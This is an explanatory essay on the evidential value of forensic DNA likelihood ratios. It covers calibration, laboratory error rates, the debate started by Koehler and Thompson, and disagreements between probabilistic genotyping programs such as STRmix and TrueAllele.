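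A Tippett plot shows the whole spread of LRs. In the version that *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) describes, one curve gives the share of contributors whose LR exceeds each value, and a second does the same for non-contributors. For both imaginary programs, just above an LR of 1, the contributor curve is at 75% and the non-contributor curve is at 25%. Program A's non-contributor curve drops to zero at 2, but program B's stays at 25% up to 2 million. A reader can find the error rate at any threshold and see how large the misleading LRs are.

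The log-likelihood-ratio cost, written Cllr, condenses the results into one number. Each test earns a penalty:

- log2(1 + 1/LR) for a contributor, and
- log2(1 + LR) for a non-contributor.

The cost is half the sum of the average penalty for contributors and the average penalty for non-contributors. *Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data* (2022) explains that a perfect system would score 0 and one that always reported an LR of 1 would score 1. Program A scores 0.43. Program B's misleading LR of 2 million has a penalty of about 21, compared with 1.6 for program A's LR of 2. This raises program B's cost to 2.9, so a court would be better off with no program than with program B.

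The cost has two parts, one for calibration and one for how well the system separates the two groups. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) warns against relying on either part alone. A program that always reported a ratio of 1 would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it would not separate the groups at all. A system for comparing glass fragments in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) had a cost of 0.0225, of which poor calibration accounted for 0.007. Such figures depend on the test samples, which should resemble the case as closely as possible, according to *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026). A low cost on clean samples from one person would be little evidence that a program works well on a faint mixture of four people.

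Morrison's argument is convincing for a program's output, but it does not apply to every laboratory mistake. An analyst either swaps two samples or doesn't, and it makes sense to ask how often swaps happen.

### Ratios too large to check

Calibration tests cannot check the largest LRs. The University of Washington's *False donors and Importance sampling*, a set of teaching slides, explains that testing an LR of x takes at least x non-contributors, because a smaller number will probably produce no LR that high. If a laboratory compared a sample with all eight billion people alive, none of whom had contributed to it, the chance of seeing even one LR of 800 octillion would be at most 1 in 10^20. The STRmix group also concedes that its plot cannot show whether very high LRs are accurate, because too few non-contributors get them.

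Importance sampling is a partial answer. The computer deliberately generates many non-contributors whose profiles fit the sample, rather than drawing them at random, then gives each less weight to correct for this. At the worked locus, a random person has genotype ab with a probability of 0.02. The computer could produce ab half the time and multiply the person's weight by 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 whenever it did. About one simulated person in a million would then match at all twenty loci, with a weight of 0.04^20. Multiplying that proportion by the weight gives about 10^-34, the same answer random sampling would give, but using only a few million simulated people.

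This checks whether the program's LRs are consistent with its own model. It cannot show that the model is right, because the simulated people are generated using the program's assumptions about allele frequencies and independence between loci. Evidence for those assumptions has to come from real populations and from calibration tests at lower LRs, and confidence in an LR of an octillion depends on extrapolating from that evidence.

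According to Hicks and colleagues, when the UK's Forensic Science Service introduced a ten-locus test, Foreman and Evett thought there was too little research on independence between loci to justify LRs above one billion, so the service reported anything higher as one billion. The cap was supposed to be temporary. Hicks and colleagues describe it as still current practice, although researchers have since found little sign of large-scale dependence between loci and laboratories now test more of them.

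A capped figure is often enough for a juror. Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 and hears an LR of one billion should end at 100,000 to 1. The cap would matter to a juror who started at 1 to 8 billion, because the same LR would bring the odds to only 1 to 8. Hicks and colleagues would round the LR to one significant figure anyway, because they think its order of magnitude is what matters. They also accept that once an expert allows for laboratory error, the probability of that error will largely determine the value of the DNA evidence.

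## The case that laboratory error limits the value of any match

If a technician accidentally contaminates a crime scene sample with the defendant's DNA, the software may report an LR in the octillions even though every calculation is correct. It compares a chart of peaks from the sample with the defendant's profile, and neither shows whether the DNA got into the sample at the laboratory.

Jonathan Koehler, a researcher on decision making, objected in the 1990s to experts who left laboratory errors out of the figures they gave juries. In *On Conveying the Probative Value of DNA Evidence*, Koehler (1996) argued that the evidence in court is a laboratory's report of a match, rather than the match itself. When a witness to a bank robbery says the defendant looks like the robber, jurors consider how well the witness could see and whether the witness had any reason to lie. Koehler wanted the same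 caution about laboratory reports. On this view, the LR should compare the probability of the report if the defendant is the source with its probability if he is not.

### Coincidence and mistake in one formula

Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, derived this ratio for a clean sample from one person. They assume that the laboratory will certainly report a match if the defendant is the source, so the top of the fraction is 1. If someone else is the source, the laboratory can still report a match in two ways:

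- The defendant has the same profile by coincidence. The probability of this is the random match probability (RMP).
- The defendant has a different profile, which has a probability of 1 − RMP, and the laboratory reports a match by mistake. The probability of that mistake, given different profiles, is the false positive probability (FPP).

The two together make up the bottom of the fraction, so

LR = 1 / [RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP)].

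If the random match probability (RMP) is 1 in a billion and the laboratory's false positive probability (FPP) is 1 in 1,000, the likelihood ratio is about 1,000. Almost all the risk of a false report comes from laboratory error, so an even rarer profile would hardly change the ratio. If the RMP is 1 in 1,000 and the FPP is 1 in 10,000, the ratio is 909, compared with 1,000 if errors were impossible. An accurate estimate of the FPP therefore matters most when the profile is very rare.

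Franco Taroni, who co-wrote the paper, later argued against putting a margin of error on the likelihood ratio. That is consistent with the paper's formula, which includes the chance of a mistake in the ratio and still produces a single number.

Thompson and colleagues then combined the formula with different prior odds. The table gives the resulting posterior odds for a random match probability of 1 in a billion.

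| Prior odds | Mistakes impossible | FPP of 1 in 10,000 | FPP of 1 in 1,000 | FPP of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 2 billion to 1 | 20,000 to 1 | 2,000 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
| 1 to 10 | 100 million to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 to 100 | 10 million to 1 | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 million to 1 | 10 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 |

Most commentators at the time put the FPP between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Thompson and colleagues added 1 in 10,000 for cases in which the laboratory had taken special care, for example by repeating the test. They based their standards for proof beyond reasonable doubt on two old sayings. Blackstone said it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer, and Starkie put the number at ninety-nine. When the other evidence is fairly strong, as in the top row, the match meets both standards at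 every FPP. In the bottom row, it meets Starkie's standard only if the FPP is zero.

A laboratory with a false positive probability (FPP) of 1% can be wrong in far more than 1% of the matches it reports. Suppose the police test 1,001 men, one of whom left the stain. The laboratory should report a match for him and, by mistake, for about ten of the others, so the chance that any one reported match is true is about 1 in 11. Thompson and colleagues use the term "false positive fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that an FPP of 1% means 99% of reported matches are right.

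### A ceiling on the software's ratio

The same reasoning extends to software, which reports a graded ratio instead of a match. Let e be the probability that a mistake put the defendant's profile into the result, given that he did not contribute to the sample. If that happened, the findings look as they would if he had contributed. If it did not, which has a probability of 1 − e, the findings are LR times less probable than if he had contributed. Once we allow for mistakes, the reported LR is worth

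1 / [e + (1 − e) / LR].

For a clean sample from one person, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the random match probability, and this becomes the formula of Thompson and colleagues with e in place of the false positive probability.

If the laboratory error rate, e, is 1 in 10,000, a reported LR of 10^9 is effectively 9,999.9 and a reported LR of 10^30 is effectively 10,000, so the extra 21 zeros make no practical difference.

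| Reported LR | Worth if e is 1 in 1 million | Worth if e is 1 in 10,000 | Worth if e is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 49.8 | 33.6 |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 9,900 | 100 |
| 10^9 | 999,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10^30 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 |

If e is the chance of a mistake that implicates the defendant, a match cannot be stronger evidence than a likelihood ratio (LR) of 1/e, however large the reported LR is. Suppose that chance were 0.001%, a rate that two of Jin and Salehi's interviewees expected jurors to ignore. A reported LR of 800 octillion would then be equivalent to an LR of only 100,000. This is still strong evidence. A juror who began with odds of 1 to 100 should end with odds of 1,000 to 1, or a probability of 99.9%.

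The formula assumes that a mistaken result looks the same as a correct one. That is reasonable for a sample swap, because the wrong person's sample gives as clear a profile as the right person's. But contamination often involves only a trace of DNA, which would seldom be mistaken for the major contributor to a strong sample. So e should include only the mistakes that could have produced the result in the case, and it will often be higher for a faint mixture than for a strong stain from one person.

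Koehler applied the same kind of limit to mistakes and misconduct outside the laboratory. In the O. J. Simpson murder trial, the defence alleged that police had planted some of the blood. If a juror thought there was a 20% chance of this, the LR for the claim that Simpson had been in contact with the crime scene could be at most 1/0.2, or 5. Koehler didn't want DNA experts to estimate this chance, because their training doesn't qualify them to do so.

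### How often laboratories make mistakes

Koehler and two colleagues estimated the false positive probability from five sets of proficiency tests, in which analysts compare samples whose sources the organisers know. The tests covered dozens of laboratories between 1988 and 1994. The rate of false matches ranged from one in several hundred to one in several thousand, which gave likelihood ratios from several hundred to several thousand.

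These figures are a poor guide to laboratories today. Thompson, who was also first author on the 2003 paper, writes in a later chapter, *Forensic DNA Evidence* (2012), that the only measured DNA error rates he knows of come from proficiency tests in the late 1980s and have little relevance to current practice. He relies instead on known cases and laboratories' own records, which show that mistakes happen but not how often.

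Some of the known mistakes had serious consequences. In Las Vegas, the police laboratory swapped two men's reference samples in a robbery case, and the wrong man spent nearly four years in prison. The swap was discovered only because the other man was later convicted in California and his profile entered a database. In Washington State, a laboratory matched evidence from an old rape to someone who would have been a toddler at the time. The laboratory had used that person's sample for training, and some of the DNA had contaminated the evidence. German police spent years looking for a woman whose DNA turned up at dozens of crime scenes. The DNA came from an employee of a company that made the cotton swabs police used to collect samples.

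The laboratories' records suggest that smaller mistakes are routine. Between 2003 and 2007, the crime laboratory in Santa Clara County, California, caught 23 contaminated evidence samples. Of these, 14 contained DNA from staff members, six contained DNA from other cases and three contained DNA from an unknown person. It also caught three sample swaps. At the laboratory in Kern County, which probably handled fewer than 1,000 samples a year, two samples from one suspect did not match each other.

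Forensic scientists sometimes take such records as evidence that quality control works, and Thompson thinks they are partly right. But a laboratory catches some mistakes only because the result looks odd. If a suspect's DNA gets into a blank control, the mistake is obvious because the control should contain no DNA, but if it gets into a crime sample, it looks like evidence against the suspect. The number of mistakes caught is therefore a poor guide to the number missed. A laboratory may also have no recorded mistakes because it keeps poor records.

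The most useful count of laboratory problems comes from the Netherlands Forensic Institute, which asks its staff to report anything that could affect the quality of a result. *Framework for Registration, Classification and Evaluation of errors* (Kloosterman, 2014) gives the totals for 2008 to 2012.

| Netherlands Forensic Institute, 2008–2012 | Number |
|---|---|
| DNA analyses | 472,127 |
| Quality problems and other issues that staff reported | 2,190 |
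| Contaminations of any kind | 501 |
| Contaminations of a crime sample | 179 |
| Sample mix-ups within the institute | 145 |
| Wrong results that reached the authorities | 21 |
| Wrong results that involved a false match | 7 |

Staff reported an issue in about 0.5% of analyses, in line with the quality failure rates published by several medical laboratories. Of the 21 wrong results, 13 arose after the laboratory work, when someone incorrectly evaluated or reported a correct analysis, so automating sample handling would not have prevented those 13.

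Seven false matches in 472,127 analyses is about 1 in 67,000, but that rate can't be used as e, for two reasons. Kloosterman expects that a significant number of wrong conclusions about the source of DNA remain undetected. The denominator is also wrong, because it counts analyses, of which one case can involve many, while e concerns only people who did not leave the DNA. Suppose each case took ten analyses and a third of the suspects were not the source, which is roughly the share that DNA testing rules out in sexual assault cases, according to Thompson and colleagues. Seven false matches would then be about 1 in 2,200. The ten is only a guess, but the calculation shows how much the rate can change while the number of false matches stays the same.

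Newer counts of this kind are hard to find. *Error rates in forensic DNA analysis* (2014), the paper on the Dutch data, describes forensic science as lagging behind other fields in publishing error rates.

Error rates have been measured better for some other forensic methods. Ypma (2024), in *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements*, used large studies of examiners to calculate LRs for their conclusions, much as Koehler did for DNA. In one study, examiners correctly linked a bullet to a gun in 1,076 of 1,429 comparisons and wrongly linked a bullet to a different gun in 20 of 2,891. The LR is the ratio of those two rates, about 109. The highest LR for any method was 376, for fingerprints, although experts and the public both expect a fingerprint identification to have an LR above 100,000. Ypma calls these ballpark figures because several of the studies deliberately used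 difficult comparisons and none included the second examiner who often checks real casework. For the same reasons, they can't be used in place of a DNA error rate.

### Whether a general rate fits a particular case

In 1996, a committee of the US National Research Council considered whether experts should combine the laboratory error rate with the random match probability, and decided against it. It gave its reasons in the chapter of its report titled "Ensuring High Standards of Laboratory Performance."

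One objection to using a general laboratory error rate was that a court needs to know whether the laboratory made a critical mistake in this case, not how often laboratories make them in general. The risk depends on factors such as the number of samples, the analyst's skill and whether anyone repeated the test, and no simple equation combines them. Koehler replied that the general rate is still the right place to start, and compared laboratories to newly married couples. About half of marriages end in divorce, yet almost any newly married couple can give good reasons why theirs will last. Laboratories can't all be better than average, even though any of them can point to experienced staff or careful checks.

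Koehler is right about where to start, but the details of a case can change e a great deal. If the laboratory had the crime profile on file before it received anything from the defendant, his reference sample cannot have contaminated the evidence. Agreement between several samples protects less than it seems to. The committee notes that they are unlikely all to suffer the same contamination, but a single mistake with a reference sample can produce several false matches. In a rape case in Philadelphia, the laboratory reported that Joseph McNeil's DNA was in three separate samples, and his lawyer could not imagine that all three results were wrong. They were wrong because the laboratory had swapped McNeil's reference sample with the victim's.

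The committee also argued that a laboratory would need an unrealistic number of proficiency tests to establish its own error rate. After 1,000 tests, the upper 95% confidence limit for the rate is 0.30% if the laboratory made no mistakes and 0.47% if it made one. A jury might think two such laboratories really differ, even though the data do not show that. Koehler agrees about individual laboratories and prefers the rate for the whole industry, because ten tests without a mistake are compatible with a rate as high as 26%. The committee objected that pooling the results could penalise the better laboratories.

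A laboratory would need about 30,000 tests without a mistake to show with the same confidence that its error rate is below 1 in 10,000, the rate in the example. Thompson and colleagues cite a proposal for two blind tests a year, in which analysts do not know they are being tested, at each of the 150 DNA laboratories then operating in the United States. The estimated cost was between $450,000 and $3 million a year. At 300 tests a year, all the laboratories together would take a century to reach 30,000.

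The committee added that past results almost certainly give the wrong error rate because laboratories correct the causes of their mistakes. Cellmark reported two false matches in its first 125 proficiency tests, changed its procedures and had none in the next 450. The committee therefore considered the overall rate of 2 in 575, or 0.35%, inappropriate. But the 450 tests are weaker evidence of improvement than they look, because Cellmark would have had about a one in five chance of passing them all even if its error rate had stayed at 0.35%. In 1995 Cellmark also admitted that it had wrongly linked the defendant to the evidence in a real rape case because of a sample swap.

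"DNA Evidence in the Legal System", another chapter of the National Research Council's 1996 report, calls the relevant error rates "exceedingly difficult to estimate". That seems right, and it is a reason not to give a jury one precise figure for e. But it does not justify reporting an LR of 10^30 as the full value of the evidence, which effectively treats e as zero. If e can only be narrowed to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, an LR of 10^30 is worth between 1,000 and 100,000. Even the top of that range is 25 orders of magnitude below the reported number.

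The National Academies committee also objected that a combined figure would stop jurors from judging coincidence and laboratory error separately. An expert could meet this objection by giving both numbers, but jurors would then have to combine them themselves. Later experiments, including one in Koehler's article, tested how jurors do this. *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence* (Kaye, 2025), part of a manual for American judges, still includes a section on whether a random match probability smaller than the false positive probability is irrelevant or prejudicial.

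The committee's remedy was a second test by an independent laboratory. If two tests each have a false positive probability (FPP) of 1 in 100 and their errors are independent, the chance that both falsely report a match is 1 in 10,000. But if half of that risk comes from contamination before the sample is divided, the contamination will affect both tests, and the combined FPP is still about 1 in 200. Retesting is also possible only if the first test left enough of the sample, and Thompson reports that many defendants find it hard to get a retest even then.

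The argument has a different problem when the suspect comes from a database. Thompson and colleagues' table combines low prior odds with an FPP of up to 1 in 100, which makes the DNA evidence look weak. They concede that swaps and contamination are less likely when a laboratory tested the two samples at different times. But the calculation also has to use the probability of a mistake that implicates this particular person. Suppose a database holds 1,000 people, one of whom left the stain, and the laboratory contaminates one crime sample in 1,000 with DNA from someone in the database. If each person is equally likely to be the source of the contamination, the probability that it implicates any one of them is only 1 in a million. The posterior odds for the person the search finds are then about 1,000 to 1, not the 1 to 1 that the table gives for an FPP of 1 in 1,000.

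Their figure does hold if the laboratory makes a separate comparison for each person and has the same chance of misjudging each one. The value of a database match therefore depends on which kind of mistake is more likely. The general limit of 1/e holds in either case if e is the probability for the person on trial.

### Correct results that support the wrong person

Some critics also count it as an error when software gives an LR above 1 to someone who did not contribute to the sample. Kalafut, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Informing the Daubert 'Known Error Rate' Criterion for DNA Evidence*, accept that gross errors such as contamination and sample swaps happen. But they think scientists would not call false support for a non-donor, meaning someone who did not contribute, an error. It is the expected performance of any system that can't separate contributors from non-contributors perfectly.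 They see the disagreement as largely a difference in terminology between scientists and lawyers. (Daubert is the US Supreme Court decision that lists a known error rate among the factors for judging scientific evidence.)

The distinction between coincidences and mistakes is sound. In the one-locus example, the 2% of non-contributors who shared the major contributor's genotype got an LR of 50 without any mistake, and that LR already reflected how common the genotype was. Adding that 2% to e would count the same coincidences twice. The formula accounts for coincidences in (1 − e)/LR, so e should include only mistakes.

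Kalafut and colleagues also reject two figures that critics have proposed as error rates. One is the probability that a non-donor gets an LR above 1, which they say systematically understates the weight of the evidence. If this happens to one non-donor in 1,000, the figure is the same for a defendant with an LR of 5,000 and one with an LR of a billion, although the evidence against the second is far stronger. The other figure is the probability that a non-donor gets an LR above the one in the case, which can overstate the evidence. In Perlin's example of a database search, this probability was 1 in 1.1 million and the LR was 67,890. A juror who took the probability to mean an LR of 1.1 million would overstate the evidence by a factor of about 16. Kalafut and colleagues think the only logical approach is to combine the LR with the prior odds.

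The criticism by Kalafut and colleagues does not rebut Koehler or Thompson and colleagues, whose argument depends only on gross errors, which Kalafut and colleagues accept can occur. Combining the LR with the prior odds gives the correct posterior odds only if the LR also accounts for those errors, and a program's output normally does not.

A laboratory can also report a false match by misreading a mixture of DNA, even when no sample was contaminated or swapped. In 1993, an Oklahoma jury convicted Timothy Durham of raping an eleven-year-old girl, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. Thompson and colleagues explain that the laboratory had not completely separated the rapist's DNA from the girl's and then misread the mixture as one man's profile, which matched Durham's. He was released in 1997, after further DNA tests excluded him. An analyst who uses software still has to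 decide how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong decision can change the LR.

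## The case that the number depends on the program and its assumptions

Before a program can calculate a likelihood ratio (LR), someone has to decide how many people contributed to the sample, which peaks to count and how to model their heights. Because competent analysts can make different choices, Lund and Iyer (2017) argue in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* that experts who report an LR should show how much it would change under other reasonable choices. Both are statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Iyer co-wrote two of the other works discussed below.

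In Bayes' theorem, jurors update their own prior odds with their own LR. When an expert reports an LR for jurors to use, the formula becomes

juror's posterior odds = juror's prior odds × expert's LR.

Lund and Iyer find nothing in Bayesian theory to justify replacing a juror's own LR with an expert's, because the theory is about one person's decisions and the expert is a second person. Jurors may still accept the expert's LR if it is close enough to the one they would have reached themselves, but nobody in the courtroom knows how close it is.

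One reason the two can differ is that the alternative proposition usually covers many possible sources. To find the probability of the DNA findings if the defendant did not contribute, we average over those sources, weighting each by how plausible it is. Those weights depend on the facts of the case, which the juror is supposed to judge. In the earlier example with twenty loci, the LR was 10^34 against a stranger and 2 × 10^10 against a full brother. Suppose a juror thinks that if the DNA isn't the defendant's, there is a 10% chance it is his brother's. The brother then accounts for nearly all of the average, and this juror's LR is about 2 × 10^11. Even if the juror puts that chance at one in a million, the LR is only 2 × 10^16.

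The expert also has to choose a mathematical model of how the data vary. Lund and Iyer illustrate this with a case that compares ten glass fragments from a broken window with five from a suspect. A textbook analysis assumes that measurements of the glass follow a bell curve with the same spread for every window, and uses a survey of 2,269 pieces of glass to estimate how windows differ. Lund and Iyer accept any curve for the differences between windows that stays within a 95% confidence band around the survey data. Many curves do, and they can give different LRs. A larger survey would narrow the band, but no survey could reduce it to a single curve.

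Lund and Iyer want the expert to repeat the calculation under several sets of assumptions, from loose to strict, and to report the range of likelihood ratios for each. They call these sets a "lattice of assumptions". The ranges form an "uncertainty pyramid" because each added assumption rules out some models and narrows the range. A court could then see which assumptions affect the ratio most, which it could not learn from a list of the assumptions alone.

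*A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* (2018) argues that Lund and Iyer misunderstand the approach, because everyone agrees that a decision maker should not accept an expert's LR without further consideration. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the expert's LR replaces the decision maker's own. But jurors still need a range of LRs, because they can hardly consider an LR further if nobody tells them how much it would change under another model.

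A more serious difficulty for Lund and Iyer is deciding which models are plausible, which they admit is a personal judgement. If "plausible" were defined broadly enough, almost any LR would look worthless. They don't think error rates solve this problem, because someone still has to judge which test samples resemble the case. They also accept that an LR can be useful without a full uncertainty analysis if there is enough test data to give the number some meaning.

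### One drug package, two programs

*Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) describes a federal drug case in which the choice of program made an enormous difference. Thompson, who also helped derive the formula for false positives, learned about the case while consulting for the prosecution, as he explains in *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin* (2023).

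The sample, taken from the outside of a plastic bag that contained drugs, held very little DNA, apparently from two people. Both programs' results supported the proposition that the defendant had not contributed. STRmix calculated that the findings were 24 times more probable if he had not contributed than if he had. TrueAllele calculated a figure between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

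The prosecution asked the court to exclude the DNA evidence, and the judge held a hearing but never ruled. Perlin, Butt and Wilson, the developers of TrueAllele, write in a letter to the journal, *Commentary on* (2024), that the prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge because of the DNA evidence and that the defendant accepted a plea agreement.

The developers of both programs stress that the two results agreed, since both pointed away from the defendant. But the results could have led a juror to opposite conclusions. Suppose other evidence had persuaded the juror that the odds were 100 to 1 that the defendant's DNA was on the bag. The STRmix result would lower those odds to about 4 to 1, still an 81% probability that it was there, while TrueAllele's 1.2 million would lower them to 1 to 12,000.

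Thompson compared the programs locus by locus and traced the gap to several causes:

- **The threshold for peaks.** The laboratory measured peak heights in relative fluorescence units (rfu) and gave STRmix only the peaks above 40 rfu. That left 24 peaks at 14 of the 21 loci. TrueAllele used ten peaks at every locus, 210 in all, and modelled the background noise instead of cutting it off.
- **The model of the mixture.** The programs differed in their modelling methods and in their estimates of how much DNA each contributor had left.
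- **Very small ratios at single loci.** Thompson describes TrueAllele's method of assigning LRs at some loci as ad hoc. Perlin and colleagues reply that the program's minimum LR comes from a validation study of alleles that fail to appear.

The propositions seem to have mattered less. Both analyses treated the sample as a two-person mixture, and Perlin and colleagues say the programs' different ways of setting up the comparison lead to the same likelihood ratio.

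The threshold mattered because the peaks above 40 rfu did not conflict with the defendant's profile. The main evidence in his favour was that some of his alleles were missing at five loci with short DNA fragments, where degraded DNA usually survives best. Either he had not contributed or his alleles had dropped out, so the LR depended heavily on the probability the program assigned to drop-out.

Thompson also criticised how both results were reported. The STRmix analyst gave the lower end of a range of LRs. For an LR above 1, this is cautious because it favours the defendant. For an LR below 1, the lower end is the figure most favourable to him, so it may overstate the evidence that he did not contribute. Thompson objected to TrueAllele's use of the word "match". Perlin and colleagues respond that TrueAllele reports a ratio of match probabilities and that forensic scientists have long used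 the word this way.

### What the developers found when they ran it again

The STRmix group and the TrueAllele developers each reran STRmix with different settings. The LRs below are all for the proposition that the defendant contributed, so a smaller number is stronger evidence that he did not.

| Analysis with STRmix | Threshold | Contributors assumed | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report in the case | 40 rfu | 2 | 1 in 24 |
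| Perlin and colleagues | 90 rfu | 2 | 1 in 3.35 |
| STRmix group | 25 rfu | 2 | 1 in 125,000 |
| Perlin and colleagues | 20 rfu | 2 | 1 in 30.5 million |
| Perlin and colleagues | 10 rfu | 2 | 1 in 4.8 million |
| STRmix group | 25 rfu | 3 | 1 in 20 |
| STRmix group | 10 rfu | 3 | 1 in 4 |

Perlin and colleagues conclude that the programs gave different results because they used different data. With the threshold set at 10 rfu, STRmix's result of 1 in 4.8 million was close to TrueAllele's 1 in 1.2 million, so the threshold accounts for most of the gap. But people choose the threshold, and Thompson had named it as one of the causes.

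Their further claim that more data gave more information doesn't quite fit their own results. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 rfu raised the number of peaks from 38 to 54, yet the evidence that the defendant had not contributed became about six times weaker. TrueAllele still had almost four times as many peaks as STRmix, so the similar LRs don't prove that the two programs treat the same data alike.

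The STRmix group interprets its reruns differently. In *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*, it agrees that the LR changes with the threshold but says that nobody can tell from the LR whether the change is an improvement. A lower threshold lets in both faint alleles and stray signals that look like alleles. Of the 11 extra peaks between 25 and 40 rfu, four fitted the defendant and seven did not. At two loci, peaks from a second contributor did not fit him, and together these loci made the findings about 1,500 times less probable if he had contributed.

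Even the two sets of reruns disagree. The STRmix group got 1 in 125,000 with a threshold of 25 rfu, while Perlin and colleagues used 20 rfu and got a figure about 240 times more extreme. Some of the difference may be due to the STRmix group's generic settings, which the group says did not meet the standard of casework. The group also warns that STRmix is imprecise for LRs below 1.

The assumed number of contributors had an equally large effect. Thompson thought the analyst should have tried three. The STRmix group saw no sign of a third person even at 10 rfu, and explains that adding an unnecessary contributor generally moves the LR towards 1. It therefore suggests weighting the LRs for two and three contributors by how probable each number is:

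LR = LR for two × P(two) + LR for three × P(three).

The group says the answer should be close to the LR for two contributors, 8 × 10^-6, because two contributors are much more probable than three. That is true only if a third contributor is extremely improbable. If the probability of a third is 1%, the LR of 5 × 10^-2 for three contributors adds 5 × 10^-4 to the weighted average, making it about 60 times the LR for two. STRmix's own function for an uncertain number of contributors gave 6 × 10^-5, which is about what the weighted average would be if the probability of a third contributor were one in a thousand.

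The group's strongest objection is that an analyst who reruns the software with different thresholds and numbers of contributors could pick the most convenient LR, which the group calls "LR shopping". Two thresholds and two numbers of contributors give four LRs, and reporting a best estimate and two bounds for each would give the court twelve numbers. The group points out that Thompson once criticised analysts for moving the criteria for a match after seeing the suspect's profile. Laboratories set their thresholds before casework begins partly to prevent this.

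Thompson said that the reruns should test whether the result was robust, and that choosing a threshold to get a particular result would be unethical. A laboratory could meet both concerns by deciding in advance which reruns to do, which LR to report and how to disclose the others. A spread from 1 in 3.35 to 1 in 30.5 million would give a court reason not to rely on any one LR, though the reruns would not show which was right. In this case, the STRmix group thinks no LR was really needed, because in its judgement the comparison already supported excluding the defendant as a contributor.

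According to the STRmix group, Thompson suggested a lower threshold because he could see faint peaks that matched the defendant. When the developers used a lower threshold and assumed two contributors, the evidence that the defendant had not contributed became thousands of times stronger.

In an earlier case, New York v Hillary, STRmix gave the more incriminating result, an LR of about 300,000 for scrapings from a victim's fingernails. The STRmix group quotes an email in which Perlin wrote that TrueAllele had found no statistical support for a match. The group says it has no firm knowledge of the TrueAllele results, but if they did differ, it suspects the threshold was again the cause.

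### Which samples give stable results

Two cases cannot show how often programs disagree. Butler and colleagues summarise 20 published comparisons. For a clean sample from one person, the choice of program hardly matters. In a comparison of EuroForMix and STRmix, the LRs for such samples agreed to at least two significant figures once the researchers had allowed for the programs' different treatments of rare alleles. EuroForMix and DNAmixtures, which share a model of peak heights, gave results identical to 11 decimal places on a logarithmic scale.

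Mixtures produce larger differences. In the same comparison of EuroForMix and STRmix, 84% of the LRs for true contributors without rare alleles were within a factor of 100 of each other, and the other 16% differed by more. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, says that mixture LRs from these two programs generally differ by no more than a factor of 10, which may be true of a typical mixture but leaves out that 16%. The comparison also revealed a coding error in how EuroForMix handled stutter.

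Small differences between programs at each locus can multiply into a very large difference in the overall LR. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.6 on one arrangement of genotypes gave an LR of 30 at one locus. If another program gave that arrangement a weight of 0.3, the LR would be 15. Over twenty such loci, the two results would differ by a factor of 2^20, or about a million.

Riman, Iyer and Vallone (2021), in *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, tested STRmix and EuroForMix on 428 mixtures of two to four people. The mixtures came from PROVEDIt, a public collection of almost 25,000 DNA profiles from known people. Both programs received the same peaks, propositions, number of contributors and allele frequencies. Some LRs still differed enough to change the verbal description of the evidence's strength, especially when a person had contributed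 little DNA or the mixture had more contributors.

The STRmix group criticised the input files and settings, and Riman and colleagues acknowledged that they had misused EuroForMix in part of the study. Some of the differences may therefore be due to the users. But Riman and colleagues also found that two systems could separate contributors from non-contributors about equally well and still give different LRs for the same sample. A system that separates the two groups well may therefore still give LRs of the wrong size, which is why many statisticians also test calibration.

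A large gap between two programs' LRs can matter little when both LRs are very high. *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (Adamowicz, Rambo and Clarke, 2022) compared MaSTR with another program, EuroForMix, on 27 mixtures. For one three-person mixture, MaSTR gave an LR of 5.82 × 10^28 and EuroForMix gave 6.62 × 10^16, a difference of about 12 orders of magnitude. Both are far above 1 million, where the European scale reaches "extremely strong support". Even with the smaller LR, a juror who began with odds of 1 to 8 billion would end with odds above 8 million to 1.

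In the most detailed study of STRmix and TrueAllele, *A tale of two PG systems* (2024), Greenspoon and colleagues made 152 comparisons using 48 DNA mixtures, each from two to four people.

| Difference between the two LRs | Number of comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a factor of 100 | 79 | 52% |
| Between a factor of 100 and 10,000 | 33 | 22% |
| A factor of 10,000 or more | 40 | 26% |

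Greenspoon and colleagues treated LRs between 1 in 1,000 and 1,000 as inconclusive. By that standard, STRmix and TrueAllele led to the same conclusion in about 91% of comparisons. Of the 14 exceptions, 12 were inconclusive with only one program, and in the other two the programs supported opposite propositions. In one four-person mixture, the LR for a minor contributor with degraded DNA was about 1.3 million with STRmix and about 1 in 13 million with TrueAllele.

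The results were much less similar for people who had contributed less than 100 picograms of DNA, roughly the amount in 15 cells. When the researchers let STRmix use peaks as low as 10 rfu in seven of the mixtures where the conclusions had differed, its LRs for these people moved closer to TrueAllele's. This supports the developers' explanation of the drug case and shows that the problem is not limited to that case.

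The results of comparisons between laboratories depend on how much of the analysis the participants do. In a 2024 study that Butler and colleagues describe, three laboratories ran STRmix on 265 profiles, using the same peaks, propositions and number of contributors for each profile. Over 92% of the LRs were within a factor of 10 of one another. This suggests that the program gives fairly consistent results, but the organisers had already made the decisions that analysts often make differently.

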